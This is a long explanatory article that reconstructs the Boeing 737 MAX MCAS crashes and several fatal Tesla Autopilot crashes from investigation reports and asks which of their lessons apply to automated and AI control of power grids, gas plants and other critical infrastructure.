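# The Boeing 737 MAX and Tesla Autopilot failures: lessons for automated control in critical infrastructure

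## Automated control, its operators and when a lesson carries over

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in 2017. One operated by Lion Air crashed after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, and one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a false reading of the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail, and both crews tried to counter it but lost control. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and US airlines did not carry passengers on it again until the end of 2020.

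Tesla Autopilot is driver-assistance software that steers a car within its lane and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the driver must also supervise despite its name. Since 2016, Teslas using driver assistance have been in a series of fatal crashes in which the car missed a hazard and the driver did not step in. In one of the earliest, in Florida in May 2016, the car drove under a truck crossing the highway. The crashes happened one at a time, over years and on different roads, and no worldwide grounding followed as it did for the 737 MAX.

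Engineers and officials often cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Tesla Autopilot failures when they discuss the software that runs critical infrastructure, meaning the systems a society depends on, such as electricity, water, gas, transport control and communications. Only some of the lessons carry over, and working out which ones requires a few ideas from control engineering and aviation safety.

### Control loops and who watches them

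Most automated control uses a control loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) divides the loop into a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures a physical property, such as pressure. The controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction. The actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats. A cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. In MCAS, the sensor was a small vane on the side of the nose and the actuator was the stabilizer. In Autopilot, the main sensors are cameras and the actuators are the steering, the motor and the brakes.

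An automated decision system is software that selects an action from sensor data and either carries it out or recommends it to an operator. The operator's role depends on how much the system does by itself. If it only recommends actions, a person must agree before anything happens. If it acts under supervision, the action goes ahead unless a person prevents it, which is much harder than approving a recommendation. If it acts alone, nobody is expected to catch its mistakes as they occur.

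The driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, illustrates the distinction. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and notice errors without any prompt. At Level 3, the car monitors the road within operating limits set by its maker, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no one to take over within its limits, because it can bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Autopilot and the version of FSD that Tesla sells to owners are Level 2 systems. The levels are defined by how responsibility is divided between car and driver, so a very capable car can still be Level 2 if its driver has to catch its mistakes.

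MCAS does not fit well on the scale used for driving automation. It moved the stabilizer without the pilots' approval, and Boeing relied on the pilots to counteract it if it went wrong.

MCAS, unlike Autopilot, was fixed-rule software, so an engineer with the specification could work out what it would do for any given input. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a set of case studies by researchers in Oxford and Bristol, likewise treats MCAS as an automated decision system with no machine learning. Autopilot uses neural networks, trained on large numbers of road scenes, to pick out lanes, vehicles and obstacles, and no one can list in advance every scene the networks will misread. The MAX failures therefore offer many lessons about bad inputs, design assumptions and approval, but very few about testing learned perception.

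### How a utility controls its plant

The lowest layer of control in a power company or waterworks consists of local controllers, small rugged computers beside the equipment that keep a pressure, flow or voltage near its target. They follow simple fixed rules and keep running if the link to headquarters fails.

Protective systems operate alongside them but have a different job. A protective relay on a power line measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, typically within a fraction of a second and without waiting for instructions from the control center. Chemical works, refineries and nuclear stations have safety shutdown systems with their own sensors, logic and valves, which bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST describes these as often independent of normal control, so that a failure in one does not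 disable the other, but it also notes that some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in one device. The change matters because much of the case for allowing clever software into normal control depends on a shutdown system that the software cannot interfere with.

The control room is the level above the equipment. Its computers collect readings from remote sites at set intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), display them, raise alarms and send new targets back to the equipment. Operators there oversee a whole network or plant and handle the slower problems, because the fast ones are over before a person could read the alarm.

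The operator of a transmission grid also depends on a computer model of the network. Meters do not cover every point on the grid and some give wrong readings, so a program called a state estimator fits the available readings to the model and calculates the most likely voltages and power flows everywhere. Another program then removes important lines and generators from the model one at a time to check whether the rest could carry the load. Operators base decisions on these results, so if the model includes a line that is out of service, they are working from a false picture of the grid.

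### Where utilities use machine learning

AI is currently used in power grids mostly to give advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes better forecasts and decision-support tools that give ERCOT's operators recommendations in real time. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, is working on tools that use large language models. One, presented in March 2026 (EPRI, 2026), answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and, in its latest version, suggests basic actions. Another sets up and runs planning studies after an engineer has approved the scope of work. EPRI was also holding a competition, using data from the Irish power system, to compare AI techniques for speeding up the calculation of which generators to run, so this use of AI was still at the benchmark stage.

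A tool that only advises engineers can still affect automatic control. EPRI's study assistant has planned tasks that include checking how protective relays coordinate and updating their settings. An engineer reviews its work, but if a wrong setting passes review and is loaded into a relay, the relay will act on it in a fraction of a second with nobody watching.

Official guidance urges caution about letting AI do more than advise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. The document places predictive models in the plant layers, to look for early signs of equipment trouble, and language models mainly in the business offices, to work on exported data. It also notes that some newer local controllers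 already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or holding a known safe state. CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can produce plausible falsehoods. EPRI says the guardrails in its alarm tool eliminate that problem, but CISA's warning makes no exception for tools with guardrails.

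The clearest case of direct control is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several AI agents were running acid gas removal there. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial which actions best meet a goal. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases, and tied them into the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) reports that the plant at first used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less power, and that operators intervened manually far less often. The same method had earlier controlled a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials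 chemical plant, first in a 35-day test and later in a year-long one. The Fadhili results measure efficiency and workload, but they don't show how the agents would respond to a false sensor reading like those in the MAX crashes.

Most automatic action in a utility still comes from fixed-rule controllers and relays. In that respect, a typical utility's automation is more like MCAS than Autopilot. Concerns about learned perception apply to a small but growing part of it.

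### How aviation grades a failure

Aircraft makers classify each possible failure by the harm it could do, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. The current US scale is in the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Class | Effect | Upper limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
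| Major | Significantly smaller margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the last figure is derived. The calculation starts with a limit of one accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours, and assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 different failures that could cause one. Dividing that limit equally among the failures allows each to occur no more than once in a billion hours.

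A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million flight hours annually. At the limit for a major failure, that fleet would have about 30 such failures a year. At the limit for a hazardous failure it would have one about every three years, and at the limit for a catastrophic failure, one in more than 300 years. A manufacturer that puts a failure one class too low therefore accepts it a hundred times as often as the correct class allows, and the mistake can go unnoticed even if every later calculation is correct.

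The FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it treats a calculated probability as some evidence of a safe design, but not necessarily enough. The rule behind the guidance, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024, years after the MAX crashes. It was partly meant to apply the same criteria across the whole aircraft, because modern systems are so interconnected that separate requirements could leave a hazard uncovered.

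Infrastructure has no common scale of this sort. A shutdown system in a process plant has to bring the risk within what NIST calls "the organization's risk tolerance", so the target can vary between owners.

### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from another industry applies to critical infrastructure only to the extent that investigators have established what caused the original failure, the same cause is present in the infrastructure, and someone has shown that the remedy works there. The last of these requirements is the easiest to skip.

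The proposal that a machine should stop itself when its supervisor fails to react comes from the Tesla crashes, where the cause is well established. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver in the 2016 Florida crash was inattentive and that Autopilot's design let him stay that way for long periods. The same condition can arise in a utility when software acts on the plant directly, as at Fadhili, and CISA warns that problems with AI in active control can escalate before operators become aware of them. When the software only advises, an inattentive operator leaves the advice unused and the plant carries on as before.

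There is a good case for the proposed remedy in a gas plant, which has a safe stopped state and shutdown systems designed to reach it whether or not anyone is watching. A transmission grid, like an airliner in flight, has no such state. Stopping the grid causes a blackout, and even a partial stop can spread. In an example from NIST, the loss of a communications link leads to the loss of one large generator, and the imbalance brings down a wide area. A grid needs a way to keep running with less automation. NIST recommends designing for that, with operators taking over more of the work in steps until they run the system by hand. The recommendation does not show that this works, so the third condition remains open for grids.

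Reaction time is another difference that can decide such cases, along with whether there is a safe stopped state. Better warnings will not help a person who has no time to use them. A driver may have a second or two, while a control-room operator often, but not always, has minutes. In May 2026 a working group of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, published guidance on data centers and other very large users of power. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* explains that these loads can change or drop away suddenly enough to limit operators' ability to respond in real time.

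When many identical units are in use, a flaw in the design affects all of them, but evidence about it also builds up quickly. This was true of the MAX, with hundreds of aircraft carrying the same software, and of Tesla, which has sold millions of cars. Many large plants are close to one of a kind and produce little evidence about rare failures. Their relays and controllers, however, are mass-produced and stay in service for 10 to 15 years or longer. Tesla can send a correction to its cars over the air, but NIST notes that owners of such plant equipment must plan outages days or weeks ahead to update it.

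The operators also differ in training. Airline pilots and control-room operators train for abnormal events and work to written procedures, while a Tesla owner needs only a driving license. Findings about inattentive drivers may well apply to professionals, and CISA warns that plant staff who rely on AI could lose their manual skills. But confirming that the findings carry over requires studies of professionals.

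## How MCAS brought down two 737 MAX airliners

The main difference between the 737 MAX and its predecessor, the 737 NG, was its larger, more efficient engines, which Boeing mounted higher and farther forward because of their size. Boeing's tests showed that at a high angle of attack, the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB took part in both crash investigations.

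A pilot normally has to pull harder on the control column as the nose rises, and the growing resistance signals that a stall is getting closer. According to the FAA (2020), without some correction the MAX's column would have felt lighter than US rules allow in a few conditions, such as near a stall or in tight maneuvers. Airliners rarely fly in those conditions, but the rules still cover them. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS to correct the rest. MCAS tilted the nose down slightly, which kept the column as heavy as the rules required and made the MAX handle like the NG.

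Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where a small stabilizer movement has a large effect. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the same effect takes a much larger movement, and raised the limit on each stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a much more aggressive one.

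### What the software did

The tail of a 737 has two kinds of surface that raise or lower the nose. The pilot moves the elevators, a pair of hinged flaps, by pushing or pulling the control column. The elevators are attached to the horizontal stabilizer, a larger surface that an electric motor tilts slowly. Pilots trim the airplane by adjusting the stabilizer with thumb switches, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the column. Two cutout switches between the seats disconnect the motor, after which pilots can trim only by turning a wheel by hand.

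The official account of the Lion Air crash is KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee. It sets out the original logic of MCAS, which worked as follows:

1. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully up.
2. It took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors and compared it with a threshold that varied with speed.
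3. If the reading was above the threshold, it trimmed the nose down, for up to about 10 seconds.
4. When the reading fell far enough, it moved the stabilizer back to where it had started.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their thumb switches, which also reset the software. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

The fifth step worked only if the pilots trimmed all the way back each time. If they trimmed only partway back, the remaining nose-down trim added to the next command. KNKT calculated that two full commands with no correction would drive the stabilizer to its nose-down limit.

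Boeing also had to override an older safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any nose-down trim, so a pilot who reacts by instinct stops a runaway trim motor. MCAS was meant to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the interruption whenever MCAS was active.

MCAS used the sensor belonging to whichever of the two flight control computers was in charge. The left computer, with the left sensor, took charge when the aircraft was powered up, and the two computers then alternated from flight to flight. Lion Air 610 was the first flight of the day, so MCAS was using the left sensor, which was faulty. The right sensor worked normally throughout.

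### The flight that landed

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old. From October 26, 2018, the speed and altitude readings on the captain's display repeatedly disappeared. KNKT later traced this to the left angle-of-attack sensor, where a coil lost its connection in the cold. The aircraft's computers detected the invalid signal and blanked the readings that depended on it, so the crews could at least see that something was wrong.

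On October 28 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the sensor with a secondhand one that read about 21 degrees too high. Its signal was steady and within the normal range, and the computers accepted it.

The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on at liftoff and stayed on for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings also disagreed, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct both. The captain compared the displays, decided that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer.

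Once the flaps were up, MCAS began trimming the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat said the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain saw that the stabilizer was moving by itself and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. When he turned the motor back on a few minutes later, the nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he cut it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. KNKT counted 12 MCAS activations over 3 minutes 40 seconds before the crew found this solution.

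The next crew never learned what had happened. The a captain of the earlier flight recorded the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light in the aircraft's log, but left out the stick shaker, the runaway trim and the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. He also filed an electronic safety report saying the trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

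### Lion Air 610

An engineer in Jakarta worked from the log entries, flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. It took off at 6:20 with 189 people on board. The stick shaker again came on at liftoff, and the airspeed readings differed. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude its radar showed.

MCAS first activated when the flaps retracted, trimming the nose down for about 10 seconds. The captain trimmed the nose back up and asked for the flaps again, which disarmed MCAS, although no cockpit indication would have shown him this. The flaps stayed out for almost two minutes and then retracted again. The voice recorder captured no discussion of the second retraction. Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times.

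The captain countered nearly all of these commands with his thumb switch and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet, but neither pilot used the cutout switches. Meanwhile, the first officer was trying to find and read the checklist for unreliable airspeed. One of its steps required a stable, trimmed aircraft, and MCAS kept undoing the trim. The crew had told air traffic control about a "flight control problem" but had not declared an emergency, and controllers gave them eight heading changes.

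About a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take over without mentioning how much nose-up trim he had been using. On the cockpit's trim scale, zero is fully nose-down, and the captain had mostly brought the reading back above 5 after each MCAS activation. KNKT's report gives the recorder data for what followed.

| Seconds after the first officer took control | MCAS trims nose down for | First officer then trims nose up for | Lowest trim reading | Pull on his column |
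|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | not given |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
| 59 | until the recording ends | none | near zero | not given |

The first officer's trim inputs were too short. He pulled back on the control column with a force that eventually reached 103 pounds, well over the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a brief two-handed effort, but the aircraft still dived. It hit the Java Sea about 11 minutes after takeoff.

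### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian Airlines pilots had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. In November 2018 the FAA had ordered a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which included using the cutout switches. On March 10, 2019, shortly after the aircraft left Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right sensor's. An airliner climbing normally cannot reach that angle, but MCAS had no check to reject the reading.

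With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this. Five seconds after he released the trim switch, MCAS acted again, and he reversed the new movement but not what remained of the first. The crew then discussed and used the cutout switches. According to the NTSB, the motor was off but the stabilizer was still set for a descent, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level.

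They now needed to turn the trim wheel by hand, but this did not work. The wheel drives a screw that tilts the stabilizer, and turning it requires overcoming the force of the air on the tail. That force grows with the square of the speed, so at 340 knots, the MAX's maximum operating speed, it is about 85% greater than at 250 knots. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft had already passed 340 knots.

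The pilots made the trim wheel harder to turn by pulling back on the control column. Pulling back tilts the elevators up, so the air presses down on the rear of the tail. Because the stabilizer pivots near its rear edge, this pressure tends to lift its front edge, which is the nose-down direction. A pilot turning the wheel to bring the nose up must also work against that load. Easing off the column briefly relieves the load, but the nose drops in the meantime, and the crew had little height to spare.

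The FAA later required Boeing to analyze and test the forces on the wheel, using a mock-up to measure how hard pilots could turn it. Boeing's results showed that the aircraft met the requirements up to its maximum operating speed. Ethiopian 302 was flying faster than that, so the results do not show that its crew could have turned the wheel.

The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the thumb switches about 32 seconds before impact, which means the motor was on again. The inputs were too short to restore the trim, and turning the motor on had reconnected MCAS. Five seconds after the inputs, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The Columbian, reporting on Ethiopia's interim findings, says the pilots pulled with up to 180 pounds of force and the aircraft reached 575 miles per hour. All 157 people on board died.

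### What the official reports blame

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators' final report lists nine contributing factors. Five concern the aircraft's design, approval and manuals, including the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly in time. Three concern the sensor's repair, its installation and the missing log entries, and the last concerns the crew.

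Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had rebuilt the sensor in 2017 and calibrated it with an instrument that had an extra "relative" setting, which measures angles from an arbitrary starting point. Investigators showed that if a technician left the instrument on that setting, the sensor could have a constant error of any size and still pass its final tests. This probably caused the 21-degree error, but nobody could examine the sensor because searchers never found it.

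A test in Denpasar should still have revealed the error. The engineer was supposed to move the sensor's vane to three positions and check the angle shown at each. When the NTSB and Boeing tried the same test on a sensor set 33 degrees wrong, the fault was obvious. The engineer said the sensor had passed, but he had not written down the readings, and the photographs he offered as proof showed a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish whether he had done the test properly.

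Lion Air also let the aircraft keep flying even though the same fault recurred. On one flight, the crew broke company rules by continuing after the captain's speed and altitude displays had failed before takeoff. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

Some of the maintenance trouble began at Boeing. All MAX aircraft were supposed to warn the crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error meant the warning worked only for airlines that had bought an optional display. About 20% had, and Lion Air was not among them. If the warning had appeared, the captain of the Denpasar flight would probably have logged it, and the Jakarta engineer would have had repair instructions that included checking the sensor's angle. Following the instructions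 he used instead would not have revealed the fault.

KNKT also criticized the accident crew. The first officer did not know the emergency steps pilots are supposed to memorize, and his training records showed earlier trouble handling the aircraft. The captain's records included a remark that his teamwork needed to improve. The two pilots worked separately and hardly talked about what the aircraft was doing. KNKT blamed the handover in particular, though it added that no Lion Air or Indonesian rule required the captain to describe how the aircraft was handling.

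Ethiopia's final report, released in December 2022, is much narrower. According to Flightradar24, it names only MCAS, acting on false sensor data, as the probable cause. This matched the government's position from the start. DW's *First Ethiopia crash report* (2019) quotes the transport minister as saying that the crew had repeatedly performed all of the manufacturer's procedures.

### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

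The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, which had read out the flight recorders, then published their own objections. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) calls this "a rare fracture" among agencies working on the same investigation. Both agencies accepted that MCAS was a cause but objected to how little Ethiopia had written about the pilots. The BEA pointed to the crew's poor coordination and wrong actions early in the flight, before MCAS activated. The NTSB argued that a crew using the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft.

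The recorder data partly support these criticisms. The runaway-stabilizer procedure told pilots to disconnect the automatic throttle, cut off the trim motor and then trim by hand. The crew followed part of this procedure by cutting off the motor, but they left the thrust at its takeoff setting and later turned the motor back on. The minister was therefore wrong to say that they had done everything in the procedure.

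The procedure allowed pilots to use the electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before cutting off the trim motor, but did not require it. A crew that went straight to the cutoff switches could end up with an aircraft too far out of trim to correct by hand, as this crew did.

The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. Ethiopia's report attributed the failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB (2023) rejected this in its second set of comments and said that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. The sensor had worked normally during the takeoff run, and then its reading suddenly jumped to 74.5 degrees, which fits an impact well. The NTSB said it had given Ethiopia evidence for a bird strike, but that Ethiopia had left this out of the final report and had offered no details to support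 an electrical fault. The NTSB's explanation is stronger, based on what both sides have published.

### How much each explanation accounts for

A false stall warning alone does not usually bring down a 737. Boeing's records for 2001 to 2018, which KNKT reproduces, list 26 cases on older 737s in which the stick shaker went off, mostly because of a bad angle-of-attack sensor. The crews turned back in 18 cases, diverted in three and carried on in four; Boeing could not tell what the crew decided in the other. None of those aircraft had MCAS. On the MAX, the same kind of fault led to one very difficult flight and two crashes within five months, so MCAS must explain most of the difference.

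Poor maintenance left the Lion Air aircraft with a false sensor reading and allowed it to fly again the next morning. Better work at any of several points would have prevented that crash, but not the Ethiopian one if the NTSB is right that the cause of the false reading was a bird strike, which maintenance cannot prevent. The dispute over the Ethiopian sensor matters for choosing a remedy, but its importance is limited because MCAS would have responded in the same way to a bird strike or a wiring fault.

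The pilots' actions help to explain why one of the three flights landed safely. That crew had a third pilot in the cockpit and a captain who knew about the new sensor because he had discussed it with the engineer before takeoff. The crew of Lion Air 610 had neither advantage, yet its captain kept control for several minutes without knowing what was causing the problem. More thorough trimming would probably have saved both of the flights that crashed, so the NTSB and the BEA were right to want the crews' performance examined. But the NTSB had found in 2019 that the pilots on all three flights did not react as Boeing had assumed, so the fault more likely lay in Boeing's assumption than in the crews.

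## How Tesla's driver assistance failed on the road

The NTSB investigated four Tesla crashes that happened from 2016 to 2019. In three of them, the car did not brake in time for a large vehicle in its path. In the fourth, it steered out of its lane toward a concrete barrier. None of the four drivers reacted. Both MAX crashes began with a false sensor reading, but the NTSB did not blame a broken sensor for any of the Tesla crashes.

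### How Autopilot steers and sets speed

Autopilot combines two functions, which the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the speed the driver sets while the lane ahead appears clear. When the sensors detect a slower vehicle, the car brakes and follows it at a set gap, and when that vehicle leaves the lane, the car speeds up again. Autosteer detects the painted lane markings and keeps the car between them, but it works only while the cruise control is on.

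The cars in the early crashes used a forward-facing camera, a radar and several ultrasonic sensors. Their forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which are meant to activate when a crash is close, depended on the same camera and radar. Tesla later relied mainly on cameras.

Autopilot on these cars monitored drivers by measuring the small turning force that a hand exerts on the steering wheel, which did not directly show whether they were watching the road. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* gives the timing of the warnings for a 2014 Model S running software from late 2017. On a divided highway at more than 45 mph, a message appeared after two minutes without any force on the wheel, or after three minutes if the car was following another. A chime sounded 15 seconds later, a second chime 10 seconds after that,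 and a third after five more seconds, when the car began slowing to a stop. Between 8 and 25 mph, the first message took 10 minutes to appear. Any detected force on the wheel reset the timer.

FSD also changes lanes, turns at intersections and responds to traffic lights and stop signs. Tesla offers it for $99 a month, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The extra tasks create new kinds of error, such as turning into oncoming traffic.

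Tesla's driverless taxis are a separate product. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified them. In October, it also opened a review of a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which covers that petition, lists four incidents and no crashes. Nobody in a Cybercab is supposed to be supervising it, so its record is weak evidence of how well drivers supervise Autopilot or FSD.

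### Why the software misses stopped and crossing vehicles

Radar is good at measuring how fast the gap to an object is closing. The gap to a parked truck closes at the car's own speed, as do the gaps to road signs, bridges and guardrails. A car that braked for all of them would be impossible to drive, so designers usually make the software discount many of these echoes. A truck crossing at a right angle causes a similar problem, because it has almost no speed along the road.

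The camera then has to recognize the object. Tesla told the NTSB that its emergency braking required the radar and camera to agree, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. The side of a long trailer or a diagonally parked fire truck may look very different from the back of a car, which is the view the camera captures most often.

A former senior safety adviser at NHTSA argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that neural networks also struggle when the road does not match their training data. The same car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun has moved. The article also describes the opposite error, phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of Tesla's Model 3 and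 Model Y. Software that brakes on weaker evidence will miss fewer trucks but will also brake more often for shadows.

Other manufacturers' systems shared these weaknesses. After the 2016 crash, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said its emergency braking was designed for vehicles crossing the car's path. In 2018, Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program, tested a harder case, in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and suddenly reveals a stationary one. Other tests with a stationary vehicle were also difficult, and several models performed inadequately.

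Cameras also have a problem with poor visibility. NHTSA found that in crashes involving FSD in glare, dust or other airborne obscurants, the system had not detected the poor visibility, or had not alerted the driver until immediately before impact. A separate investigation into this problem had grown to nine incidents and one death by March 2026, according to Electrek.

### Four crashes the NTSB investigated

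In each crash, the software failed to handle a hazard, and the driver then failed to compensate. The table lists the two failures separately.

| Crash | Speed at impact | What the car did | Time the driver had | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | 74 mph | Never detected a truck crossing the road | Up to 10.4 seconds | No braking or steering |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | 31 mph | Detected a parked fire truck 0.49 seconds before impact | 3 to 4 seconds | No braking or steering |
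| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | 71 mph | Steered out of its lane toward a barrier | About 7 seconds | No response; probably playing a phone game |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | 69 mph | Did not stop for a truck crossing the road | Roughly 3 seconds | No braking or steering |

At Williston, a truck coming the other way turned left across the path of a Model S. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. The afternoon was clear and the road was straight. The car had come over a crest 1,132 feet from the point of impact, and at 74 mph it took 10.4 seconds to cover that distance. Another driver, who was behind the truck, saw the Tesla coming and thought it would have to slow down.

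The Tesla driver's last action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It had shown its visual warning seven times, and each time he responded enough to stop the warning sequence. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or a computer, although two of his devices were too badly damaged to rule it out. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had had enough time to prevent the crash. It named the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's overreliance on the automation, as the probable cause, and Autopilot's design as a contributing factor.

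The Culver City crash injured nobody, but it shows most clearly how the cruise control can make a missed hazard worse. A Model S was following a large vehicle at about 21 mph in a freeway carpool lane. A fire truck was parked across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. When the vehicle ahead moved right to go around the fire truck, the Tesla had nothing left to follow and accelerated toward its set speed of 80 mph. The collision warning came when the car was about 20 feet from the truck, and the emergency brakes never came on.

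The driver told a police officer that the radio had distracted him, and later told investigators that he had been having coffee and a bagel. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone or some other device. The driver saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but did not see the fire truck. Autopilot had not detected his hands on the wheel for 3 minutes 41 seconds, but it gave no warning in that time because the limit in slow traffic was 10 minutes. The owner's manual, which he had not read, included a warning about this situation, in which a vehicle ahead moves aside to reveal a stationary one. The NTSB said an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This time it listed Autopilot's design among the probable causes, rather than as a contributing factor.

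At Mountain View, the software itself created the danger. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* describes a Model X approaching a left-hand highway exit. A gore area, a paved wedge leading to a concrete barrier, separated the exit lane from the main lanes. Autopilot steered left into the wedge. Investigators suspected that faded lane lines, bright sunlight and a vehicle close ahead had caused this error. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the car began to move left about seven seconds before impact. It then was no longer following another vehicle and sped up, much as the Culver City car had done.

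The driver died of his injuries. The NTSB listed Autopilot's steering first in its probable cause, followed by the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to likely distraction by a phone game and to overreliance on Autopilot. It said ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. His injuries would probably have been less severe if the barrier's crash cushion had been working. A Toyota Prius had damaged the cushion 11 days before the crash, according to the preliminary report in the AI Incident Database, and California had not repaired it.

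The Delray Beach crash was much like the one at Williston. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway without fully stopping at the stop sign, and a Model 3 went under its trailer, killing the driver. According to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*, he had switched Autopilot on only about 10 seconds before the crash, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for nearly the last eight seconds. A warning that takes minutes to appear would come too late in a case like this.

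The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* allows an estimate of how long the Delray Beach driver had to react. The truck was moving at about 11 mph, or 16 feet a second, and the car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint. On the Williston truck, the impact was about 45 feet from the front. If the Delray Beach truck was a similar length, its front entered the car's lane roughly three seconds before the collision. That is little time at 69 mph, although a driver watching the road might also have noticed the truck rolling past its stop sign.

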